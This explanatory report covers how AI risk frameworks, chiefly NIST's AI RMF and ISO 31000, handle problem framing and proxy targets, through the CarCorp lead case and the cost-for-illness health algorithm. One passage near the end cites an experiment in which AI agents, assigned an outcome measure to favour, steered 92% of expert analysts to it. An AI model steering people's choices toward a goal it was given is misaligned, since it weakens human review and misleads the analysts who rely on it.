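# How AI Risk Management Frameworks Treat Problem Framing and Design Assumptions

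## What AI risk management frameworks cover, and what problem framing is

An AI risk management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should find, assess, reduce and monitor the risks of its AI systems. Such documents multiplied in the early 2020s. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, collected 16 of them in November 2022. Nine came from government agencies, and ten were published or last updated that year. Frameworks typically set out who is responsible for what and include checks for bias, security, privacy and reliability.

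All of that presupposes that somebody has already decided which goal the system serves, what it should predict, which records it learns from and what happens to the people it scores. Problem framing, which researchers also call "problem formulation", means turning a broad goal into a specific task for a system. It rests on design assumptions, which are things the designers take to be true about the world, the data, the users or the system, and on which the design depends. How far a framework addresses these earlier choices depends a good deal on where its process begins, and most frameworks took their process from one standard.

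### The risk management cycle

That standard is ISO 31000, a set of guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the current edition, *Risk management* (2018).

An employer that wants software to screen job applicants would, under ISO 31000, first set the scope, context and criteria. This means deciding what it wants the software for, who has a stake in it, and how much risk of each kind it will accept. The employer then identifies risks (the software might turn away qualified older applicants, or leak their CVs), analyses how likely and how serious each one is, and compares the results with its criteria. It treats risks that don't meet the criteria through measures such as retraining the model, adding a human reviewer or dropping the project. Throughout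 the process, it monitors risks, consults stakeholders and keeps records, and it returns to earlier steps when it learns something new.

AI frameworks mostly keep this sequence but rename its parts. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* found that all the frameworks it compared follow a similar, sometimes functionally equivalent, process. A draft table from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), matches the four functions of NIST's own framework to the clauses of an AI-specific standard that builds on ISO 31000. "Map" corresponds to context, criteria and risk identification; "measure" to analysis and monitoring; "manage" to treatment; and "govern" to leadership and the assignment of roles.

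ISO also defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so risk is measured against the organisation's own objectives. If the employer's objective is to hire people who sell a lot, a tool that dependably finds them carries little risk by this definition, even if the objective is unfair to some applicants or poorly reflects what the business needs. The employer could count fair treatment among its objectives, and ISO's introduction mentions setting objectives as well as achieving them, but the definition gives nobody a particular reason to reconsider the goal. The OECD, in the glossary to its due diligence guidance for AI, instead defines risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society.

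### Voluntary documents, and two levels of requirement

No law obliges an organisation to follow ISO 31000 or the best-known AI frameworks in the same tradition, though it may face pressure to do so from contracts, customers or regulators. Congress directed NIST to write its framework, but NIST describes it as guidance for voluntary use, and users may adopt only some of its categories. ISO does not allow ISO 31000 to be used for certification, so a customer cannot ask a supplier for a certificate. Binding duties can exist alongside voluntary frameworks. The law firm Freshfields notes that when the OECD published its voluntary guidance in February 2026, national supply chain laws imposed due diligence duties covering some AI-related risks.

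AI risk management frameworks set requirements at two levels, organisational and technical. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the list of outcomes at the centre of the agency's framework, includes many of both. At the organisational level, it calls for documented roles and lines of communication, risk training for staff and partners, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. At the technical level, it calls for teams to monitor the system in production and evaluate its security, resilience, fairness and bias.

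Problem framing happens at both levels. An executive picks the goal, a data scientist picks the database column that will stand for it, and each can assume the other has thought about the step between. Many frameworks nominally cover this early period. In the inventory by Xia and colleagues, nine of the 16 frameworks come with a statement of which stages of a system's life they apply to, and all nine include planning and requirements. But a framework can include a stage without specifying what anyone has to ask during it.

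### From goal to action

Problem framing leads from a broad goal to a task, a target variable, data, a success metric, a decision threshold and finally an action. For example, an employer who wants a better sales force might set the task of ranking applicants by how well they would do. A model needs a measurable quantity to learn from, so the team picks a target variable, which is the quantity it trains the model to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives sales figures as an example. The data could be the records of past hires, and the success metric would then measure how closely the model's predictions match what those hires sold. A decision threshold turns each predicted figure into a yes or a no, which determines the action, such as offering an interview.

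Sales figures here are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies are hard to avoid, since no database directly records who is a good employee. A proxy's quality is called its construct validity, which *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) explains as the extent to which a measurement reflects the concept behind it. The best-known failure is a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

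Even people with training confuse the concept with the target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports on a class of 37 students who had all taken at least one machine-learning course and had to describe a predictive task in a field of their choice. In the group that chose organ transplants, some wrote that the model decides who *should* receive an organ, while others wrote that it predicts who *would* receive one at a given hospital. These are different systems, and the second learns past practice, including any flaws in it.

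Tests on the finished model often cannot catch a bad target. For example, Passi and Barocas point out that arrests are a racially biased record of crime. A team that trains a model on arrests will probably test it on arrests too, so the performance figures will show how well the model predicts arrests but not the gap between arrests and crime.

Problems can also arise at later steps. A developer of essay-scoring software told Guerdan and colleagues about tuning a model to the most prominent metric in the literature. The model did well on that metric but almost never gave an essay the top mark, so some students submitted 30 or more attempts in pursuit of a perfect score.

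Each link carries design assumptions. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Kommiya Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) draw on informal logic to define an assumption as a premise that supports a conclusion. If the premise is false, the conclusion loses that support. For example, the premise "sales figures show who is good at the job" supports the conclusion "the model should predict sales figures". The 22 machine-learning practitioners they interviewed seldom set out their assumptions this way. They treated the deepest ones as givens, such as the belief that numbers can model human behaviour, without which, one developer said, "there's no work". They looked for others only when a result surprised them, and often recorded assumptions in change logs or bare lists without the reasoning behind them.

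### How CarCorp decided what a good lead was

Passi and Barocas describe how a chain of this kind developed. One of them spent six months of 2017 doing fieldwork and working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company, and the paper follows a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp sells car dealers "leads", which are the details of people who want a car loan but have low credit scores (between 300 and 600) or a limited credit history.

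The business goal was to keep dealers as customers, and the project manager thought this required better leads. Colleagues disagreed about what made a lead better. Some judged leads by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They settled on financeability, the chance that the dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers approve different people, the task became predicting which dealer was most likely to approve each person.

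Matching required records of dealers' past decisions, but CarCorp had few because dealers gained little by sharing them. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting these records, and meanwhile both teams looked for data CarCorp already had. Credit scores weigh heavily in loan approvals, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. The teams then planned to predict the score for everyone else, but found that the ranges overlapped, since one supplier might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. Business analysts suggested using only two classes because they believed, from market analysis and industry wisdom, that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval. The task had changed from matching to classifying each person's score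 as above or below 500.

By then a credit score was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for financeability, and financeability was a proxy for quality. The classification version could serve the original goal only if roughly the following assumptions held, whether or not anyone stated them at the time.

| Link | Classification version at CarCorp | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
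| Goal | Better leads, so that dealers keep buying | Poor leads are what drives dealers away |
| Task | Sort people into financeable and not | One answer fits all dealers |
| Target variable | Credit score above or below 500 | The score stands in well for a dealer's decision |
| Data | Score ranges for about a tenth of leads | The ranges are accurate, and people with a known score resemble those without |
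| Success metric | Accuracy | Wrongly dropping a person costs no more than wrongly keeping one |
| Decision threshold | 500, already part of the target | The trade wisdom is right |
| Action | Recommend only people above 500 | Dealers have no use for the rest |

The classification version prevailed because CarCorp had some data for it and hardly any for the alternative. According to Passi and Barocas, the people on the project did not explicitly debate the ethics of what they were building.

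Matching would have given nearly everyone scored some chance of reaching a dealer, the one most likely to lend to them. With classification, a person below 500 may never reach any dealer, even if dealers have financed such people before. Passi and Barocas still don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it learns from dealers' past choices and would carry forward any prejudice in them. A flat cut-off might put people in front of dealers who would otherwise have passed them over. Which version is preferable depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or about correcting dealers' habits.

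These effects follow from the design, but nobody observed them in practice because the project never got that far. The models did barely better than chance on people in the 476–525 range, which spanned the cutoff. Free tax data by zip code did not help, the team decided against paying for more data, and the project stopped two months later. A business analyst afterwards attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one bad credit history from another. That explanation addressed why the classifier failed, but no longer addressed whether CarCorp could have improved its leads some other way.

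Passi and Barocas chose this project because its framing work was easy to see, so it may not be typical, but they report similar dynamics in several others. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care. The interviewees weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and the ease of moving a model to a new setting, and they often compromised on validity. They applied stricter standards to performance. One interviewee decided whether a project went ahead using a cut-off of 0.7 on AU-ROC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance). Another, working on complications of diabetes, replaced a heart outcome with a kidney outcome because the heart outcome was hard to predict.

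By contrast, a third interviewee had a model that flagged patients at risk of coeliac disease and predicted their test results with good accuracy. But the patients with test results were people who had already looked ill to their doctors, while the model was meant for everyone who came into the clinic. The accuracy figures did not reveal this problem, and someone found it only by thinking about where the data came from. The team could not find a way around it and gave up the project.

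### Four questions to put to a framework

Whether a framework would have made a difference at CarCorp depends on what it would have required its users to do about the choice between matching and classification.

1. What does it ask about framing and assumptions? Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues find that most toolkits simply prompt people to list their assumptions, which does little for the ones they take as given. "Why this target, and which others did you reject?" would have been harder to answer at CarCorp without mentioning the missing dealer data.

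2. Who answers? The 500 line came from business analysts, the work on the ranges from a data scientist, and the definition of quality from discussions between their teams. A form that only the data scientists fill in would miss much of this.

3. Who may challenge the answer? In Passi and Barocas's account the choice lay with staff of CarCorp and its parent company, and neither dealers nor borrowers had a part in it. Consulting them would not necessarily have changed that. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 described consultation as working "through influence rather than power", wording that ISO removed in 2018 along with the rest of the definition.

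4. What follows from a bad answer? NIST expects the early mapping work to inform a go/no-go decision, that is, a decision on whether to design, build or deploy the system at all. Elsewhere the consequence may be more paperwork. A designer who worked with state organisations told Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues about a risk questionnaire whose users had to follow it up with a plan for controlling the risks. Some of them objected that a team could propose "the most horrific AI system" and still go ahead, so long as it wrote the plan.

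## The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. This care is expensive, so health systems rely on software to find the patients who would gain most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Vendors normally keep their algorithms secret, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) drew on the inputs, scores and training objective of one of the largest. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, and traced the gap to the variable the algorithm was trained to predict.

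### How need became cost

Health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from extra care. That benefit is hard to estimate for each person, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Databases don't record need directly, so the developer had its model predict total medical spending over the coming year instead. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race.

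Cost was a defensible choice because sick people generate medical bills, insurers record those bills carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that the programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home.

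Cost is a flawed measure of illness because it also depends on how much care a person receives. Everyone in the study had insurance, yet Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or children to see a doctor. Mistrust and doctors' biases probably matter too. In one trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

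In a hypothetical case, Carol has four chronic conditions and lives near her clinic. Her insurer spends $3,000 a year on each condition, or $12,000 in all. Denise has five conditions, but she has no car and works shifts, so she misses appointments and her insurer spends only $2,000 on each, or $10,000. Suppose a model predicts both totals exactly, and the programme takes anyone above $11,000. Carol gets a place and Denise, who is sicker, doesn't. Denise would need a sixth condition to match Carol's score. Predicting spending more accurately wouldn't help her, because the predictions are already exact, but a model that predicted the number of conditions would rank her first.

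### Equal costs, unequal illness

The study covered primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

For each patient and year, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with the patient's subsequent costs and illness. They took costs from insurance claims and measured illness from medical records, mainly by counting active chronic conditions. They then tested whether the score was calibrated across races, meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, a calibrated score satisfies E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

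The equation roughly held when Y was cost but failed when Y was illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier long-term studies, the gap in blood sugar implied a 30% difference in mortality.

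The researchers simulated selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have that year, data that no algorithm could have in advance, so the 46.5% figure does not show what a better algorithm would achieve.

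### Changing the target

A second experiment is a better guide to what a new target can achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and inputs each time and changing only the target variable. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk in data held back from training.

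| Target variable | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, but none does badly on the others, so a team choosing on overall performance could have justified any of them. The racial make-up of the top group varies far more than performance does. Switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients in that group.

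The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two groups tried changing only the model's target, replacing it with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned further work on measures of health and hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

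### The developer's defence

The study in *Science* did not name the developer, but newspapers identified it as Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Optum sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company responded that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

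That was correct, and forecasts of spending have proper uses. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) discusses such models in health insurance, where they help insurers set prices and reserves. It also warns that predicted spending alone may be the wrong criterion for finding people who would benefit from more care, and hospitals used Impact Pro for that purpose.

Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that the company also argued the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important. An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, asked whether the problem was the tool or how one medical centre had used it. The developer's own replication partly answers her question, because the gap in illness also appeared in its national data.

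The study's enrollment data also show that doctors, who had contextual information from each patient's records, corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

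In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive and called on the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They described the results as unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

### What a test of the finished model can find

A hospital could have run several sensible tests on Impact Pro before using it. The table shows what the hospital would have found, based on figures from Obermeyer and colleagues.

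| Check | Result at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Do patients with higher scores go on to cost more? | Yes |
| Do Black and White patients with the same score cost the same? | Roughly |
| Does the model use race? | No |
| Does the programme's cutoff select too few Black patients for their numbers? | No. They were 17.7% of those selected and 11.9% of the sample |
| Are Black and White patients with the same score equally ill? | No. At the cutoff, they had 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions |

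A tester could run the first four checks without knowing what the score was for, and all four would have been reassuring. The last check also tests the finished model, and the hospital already had the data for it. But nobody has a reason to run it until someone says that the score is supposed to track illness.

Researchers still disagree about what would have caught the problem. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), a review, suggests that a metric independent of the model's performance might have exposed the disparity during development. The usual metric of that kind compares how often a model selects each group. Here it would have made the model appear to favor Black patients, because the model selected them more often. But the hospital's Black patients were also sicker on average, and the model still didn't select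 them often enough.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to getting this right in *RISED*, a proposed method for evaluating clinical systems before deployment. They argue that standard parity checks could not have flagged this model, and they compare predictions with an independent measure of clinical need. But they treat that comparison as a diagnostic rather than a pass-fail test, so a bad result would not by itself block deployment.

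### Choosing a better target

In 2021 two of the original researchers, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, and four co-authors published *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that want to check their own algorithms (Obermeyer, Nissan et al., 2021). The playbook asks organisations to write down each algorithm's ideal target, which is what it should predict, and its actual target, which is the variable it does predict. The actual target can be hard to identify. In the playbook's worked example, the head of a population health team says only that a "risk engine" predicts risk, and the reader learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts cost.

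The guide gives several more examples of mismatched targets, including an index that US emergency departments commonly use to rank arriving patients. The index depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects each patient to use, which varies with race and insurance as well as urgency. At one hospital, the researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then turned the list into diagnoses and test results they could find in the records. By this measure, the index identified critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

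Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues advise an organisation that finds a mismatch to retrain the model on something closer to the ideal target. If it has no such data, it should consider collecting some, and if nothing works, it should suspend or drop the algorithm. One of their partners wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had a blood sugar test. The partner trained a model on the patients who had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested people at highest risk.

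The replacement target can be biased too. The guide acknowledges that a patient has to see a doctor before anyone records a chronic condition. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the effect with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a person with diabetes. Its scores underestimate the risk of actually having diabetes for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The count of chronic conditions in the original study probably has the same flaw to some degree. If so, the true gap in illness was larger than the researchers measured.

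How much an organisation can improve its prediction target also depends on why the ideal target is missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes things nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from things people could measure but don't because of practical barriers. It puts detailed assessments of health needs in the second group, so health-care organisations can often get a better target by spending more time and money.

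Even a good measure of illness can differ from what a hospital needs to predict. To decide who needs extra care, a hospital needs to know how ill each person would become without it, but its records show how ill people became with whatever care they got. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that choosing better labels (the recorded values a model learns from) can solve the substitution of cost for illness but cannot fully solve this problem.

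*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) offers a partial remedy for teams that have only cost data. It used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released to train simple and complex models to predict cost, then checked how well each one identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some predictors could improve both accuracy and equity, likely because extra predictors, such as detailed past spending, help a model predict who gets care as well as who is ill. This finding qualifies the 2021 guide's advice to concentrate on the target and not on the inputs.

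### Proxies in recent research

Some recent tools check for a bad target before anyone builds the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) introduces a metric called AEquity and applies it to the same case. Using records from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, it compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and reported that the metric could identify the least biased. Because the comparison needs so little data, a hospital could run it early in a project, but someone would still have to propose chronic conditions as a possible target.

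People increasingly leave that step to AI systems as well. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictive models, including one that would choose patients for a care programme. They looked for code that failed to account for the programme's effect on past patients. If a programme works, the patients it helped have lower costs afterwards, so a model trained on their records will wrongly classify them as people who never needed help. One fix is to train only on patients who were not in the programme.

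When the prompt gave no hint, none of the 180 usable health-care answers from the older language models addressed this problem, and only 3 of 150 from the newer ones did. In 40% of the newer models' answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the prompt described in plain language how the programme affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models got it right 99% of the time.

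Zhang and Coston used the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released and kept cost as the outcome, though they noted that it is an imperfect proxy for need. An answer that passed their test would therefore still have predicted cost, which is the wrong target for finding the sickest patients. They leave proxies to further study, partly because a poor proxy has no comparably simple fix in code. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which each expert analyst's AI agent was randomly assigned an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure. A human reviewer may therefore not catch a poor choice.

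Other papers call for teams to justify the target at the start. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) asks in its first stage, model definition and design, whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A team could answer with a bare yes. That would be harder with the review questions in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026), which include whether the proxy tracks the concept it stands for in every population where the model will run, and whether it might reflect access, cost or referral patterns instead.

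Adebamowo and colleagues argue that cost would have passed a conventional check of construct validity, since it reliably measures how much care people use. This criticism of construct validity seems too harsh. Cost would pass as a measure of care use, but the hospital was trying to measure need, and checking cost against need exposed the problem.

Their proposal is more specific than most about what should happen after a bad answer. Reviewers could narrow the claims a study makes, approve it on condition that the researchers document their choices, or reject it if it proposes clinical use in a population where the measure is already known to fail. They want this review added to existing oversight because they think AI risk frameworks call for documentation and monitoring but largely don't subject the adequacy of targets and labels to formal audit.

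## The NIST framework, its Playbook and the 2026 draft revision

NIST released the best-known AI risk framework, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) 1.0, on 26 January 2023. One of its four functions, Map, is largely about decisions made before a model exists, and NIST's guidance on Map mentions proxy targets by name. But each organisation chooses which parts to use, sets its own limits on risk and judges its own answers, so whether using the framework reveals a bad target depends a great deal on who is using it. The complaint that AI risk frameworks have teams document a target without examining it is therefore only partly true of this one.

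### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The core of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, grouped into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. In Map, which has 18 of the subcategories, an organisation works out what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. Measure covers tests and metrics, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds.

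Each subcategory describes a result but not how to achieve it. For Map 1.4, the result is that the organisation has "clearly defined" the business value of the system or the context of its business use. NIST doesn't specify how good the definition must be or who should judge it.

NIST expects most users to set up Govern and then begin with Map, but it lets them take the functions in any order. A reviewer from the consultancy Avanade, in notes on NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022), called this "a bit odd" and wanted a recommended order. The order matters for problem framing, because a team that reaches Map after training its model will mostly be describing a target it has already chosen.

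Measure also depends on Map. Eight of the 13 subcategories for evaluating a system, including those on safety, privacy and fairness, refer back to what the organisation identified in Map. For example, if the employer who ranks applicants using past hires' sales figures doesn't note during Map that some good salespeople had poor territories, it has no particular reason to test for that during Measure.

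The subcategories are a sentence or two long, so most of the practical detail is in the Playbook, a companion website. For each subcategory, the Playbook gives background, suggested actions, questions for organisations to answer in their documentation, and usually a reading list. NIST (2022) published draft Playbook guidance for the Govern and Map functions in August 2022 and left Measure and Manage for later. Most of the current guidance on framing is on a single page, NIST's *Map*.

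### Purposes, goals and business value

Map 1.1 comes closest to problem framing. Under it, an organisation understands and documents the system's intended purposes, its potential beneficial uses, the laws and norms that apply, and the settings where it will run. NIST also lists considerations: the system's users and their expectations, its potential benefits and harms to people, the organisation's assumptions about the system's purposes, uses and risks, and related tests and metrics.

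The employer could write that the purpose is to rank applicants for sales jobs, and that it assumes past sales figures show who is good at the job. That would be some progress, since the practitioners whom Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues interviewed tended to leave their deepest assumptions unstated. But Map 1.1 doesn't require the employer to justify the assumption or list the targets it rejected.

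NIST goes further in the Playbook, where its guidance on Map 1.1 opens with a warning that "highly accurate and optimized systems can cause harm". It suggests that organisations identify whether an alternative without AI, such as having people collect and evaluate the information mostly by hand, would lead to more trustworthy outcomes. It also suggests examining how changes to a model affect later decisions. In its example, which is close to the employer's case, changing the objective function (the quantity a model is trained to maximise or minimise) may alter how many candidates get an interview. An employer who tried this with two targets, such as sales figures and managers' ratings, would be doing roughly what Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness.

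The documentation questions for Map 1.1 are weaker. Three of the four are about who is responsible for what, and the fourth is whether each component's output suits the context in which people will use it. An organisation could answer all four well without explaining its choice of target.

The reading list for Map 1.1 shows that NIST's staff knew the research on this. Under "Problem formulation", it includes Passi and Barocas's study of CarCorp and *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, a 2021 article by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz. Under "When not to deploy", it includes a short piece whose title also covers designing and building. But a reading list is a weak way to pass on these lessons, because a product team can complete every suggested action without reading anything on it.

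Map 1.3 covers the organisation's mission and its goals for the technology, and Map 1.4 covers business value. Both subcategories more or less take the goal as given and require the organisation to understand, define and document it. Map 1.4 adds that an organisation assessing an existing system should re-evaluate its business value. This could help a hospital that bought its software years ago, if nobody there remembers exactly why.

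Here too the Playbook goes further than the framework. Under Map 1.3, NIST suggests reviewing the system's purpose in light of societal values, looking for conflicts between those values and the organisation's stated principles, and flagging "latent incentives" that may contribute to harm. NIST doesn't define latent incentives, but it explains under Map 1.4 that an organisation's mission and the system's purpose create incentives for the people who design and deploy it. CarCorp is a plausible example. It earned money by selling leads to dealers, so its staff had much more reason to think about what dealers would buy than about the borrowers a classifier would drop.

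Under Map 1.4, NIST suggests that organisations reconcile any documented concerns about a system's purpose with their mission statements and AI principles, and reconsider systems whose impacts don't reflect their values. Employees with concerns can cite this guidance. However, each organisation writes its own principles, and an organisation whose principles are vague will find few conflicts with them. The check against societal values in Map 1.3 is broader, but NIST leaves the organisation to decide what those values are.

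### Risk tolerance and requirements

In Map 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, meaning the level and type of risk it will accept in pursuing its mission. The Playbook points organisations to existing legal, professional or industry limits and has them define a "reasonable" tolerance where none exist. *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), by five UC Berkeley researchers, quotes and agrees with the second draft's statement that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It also agrees with a passage in which NIST wrote that development and deployment should stop in some of the highest-risk cases, such as when severe harm is already occurring, until the risk is sufficiently reduced.

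An organisation's risk tolerance determines how it responds when other parts of the Map function reveal a problem. NIST suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation won't deploy a system, or will retire it early. If the risks are too hard to map, the organisation may consider not going ahead. NIST adds that decisions about whether to proceed can take account of stakeholders' feedback but should remain independent of their financial or reputational interests. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the organisation making the decision usually has the largest financial interest in it.

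Map 1.6 concerns system requirements, such as NIST's example that a system must respect its users' privacy. The Playbook warns that when written requirements are missing or incomplete, teams may overlook what the business and its stakeholders need, fall into groupthink and confirmation bias, and think only about computation. To prevent this, it recommends interviews with users, research on the people a system will affect, and regular contact with outsiders about design decisions.

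Under Map 1.6, NIST addresses problem framing directly when it recommends including potentially affected groups in "the formulation of priorities, definitions and outcomes" during impact assessments. At CarCorp, this might have meant asking borrowers, as well as dealers, what counted as a good lead.

Map 1.6 also has the best documentation question in this part of the Playbook: "What justifications, if any, has the entity provided for the assumptions, boundaries, and limitations". An employer who answered it properly would have to explain why sales figures show who is good at the job. The words "if any" make it easy to answer that there is no justification, though even that answer would be worth recording.

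### Constructs and proxies

Map 2.1 covers defining the specific task, such as classification or recommendation, and the methods for carrying it out. NIST explains in the Playbook that a clearer and narrower task makes benefits and risks easier to map. But a narrow task can also be the wrong one. CarCorp's switch from matching to classification narrowed its task but took it further from the goal of better leads.

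Map 2.3 covers the technical side of framing, under the heading of scientific integrity and TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Organisations document how they designed their experiments, how they collected and selected data, and whether that data is available, representative and suitable. The last item on the list is "construct validation", which means checking that a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture, but the framework does not explain how to do this.

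In the Playbook, NIST also warns that when the right data is hard to find, teams may choose data because it is available rather than because it suits what they want to model. It adds that reusing old datasets can separate the data from its original time and social setting, which casts doubt on any proxy based on it. NIST suggests documenting the assumptions behind "constructs and proxy targets" and behind indices for things that can't be observed directly, such as "hireability", "criminality" and "lendability". Lendability is almost the same as CarCorp's financeability.

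Other suggestions for Map 2.3 apply after a team has written down its assumptions. NIST recommends regularly discussing with stakeholders whether design assumptions are valid, and having a process to test whether assumptions about where the system will run are still accurate. It also recommends methods for working out how a proxy and the underlying concept are causally related, and that independent evaluators be able to corroborate the tests.

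A team that did all this would have a good chance of catching a bad proxy. But Map 2.3 alone has 16 suggested actions, some with several parts, and NIST doesn't rank them. NIST suggests that the team document its choice of target, but these actions don't include comparing the proxy with other candidates or explain what to do if it turns out to be poor.

How an organisation words a system's purpose also affects what counts as a successful test. NIST (2023), following ISO, defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". If the employer gives the intended use as "predicting sales", it can validate the model by showing that its predictions are accurate. If it writes "identifying people who would be good at the job", it also needs evidence that sales are a fair measure of that. Both descriptions are honest, but the first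 requires less evidence, so an organisation in a hurry has a reason to choose it.

### Benefits, costs and the go/no-go decision

The first three subcategories of Map 3 cover expected benefits, potential costs and the scope of the application. For benefits, the Playbook suggests comparing the system with human performance or another standard benchmark and asking the people it would affect whether they see the benefits too. For costs, it suggests identifying who could be harmed, how and when, and involving outsiders where harms aren't obvious. The costs in Map 3.2 include non-monetary ones and can come from how a system functions as well as from its errors. Including both sources matters because a model with a bad target can harm people even if it makes few errors measured against that target.

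NIST again favours systems with a narrow scope. It contrasts an open-ended public chatbot, whose risks are hard to map, with one that uses scripted responses for a particular task. It also suggests considering limits on where a system operates and how long it runs before retraining.

By the end of Map, NIST expects an organisation to know enough to inform an initial go/no-go decision. The decision is initial because NIST wants organisations to return to Map as circumstances change, and it lists removing a system from design or use as an option after later testing.

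NIST is less clear about who makes the decision. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, but NIST also says that all "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active part in the system's life, share responsibility for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool. Several teams at CarCorp shared the choice of task, but this didn't lead them to debate its ethics.

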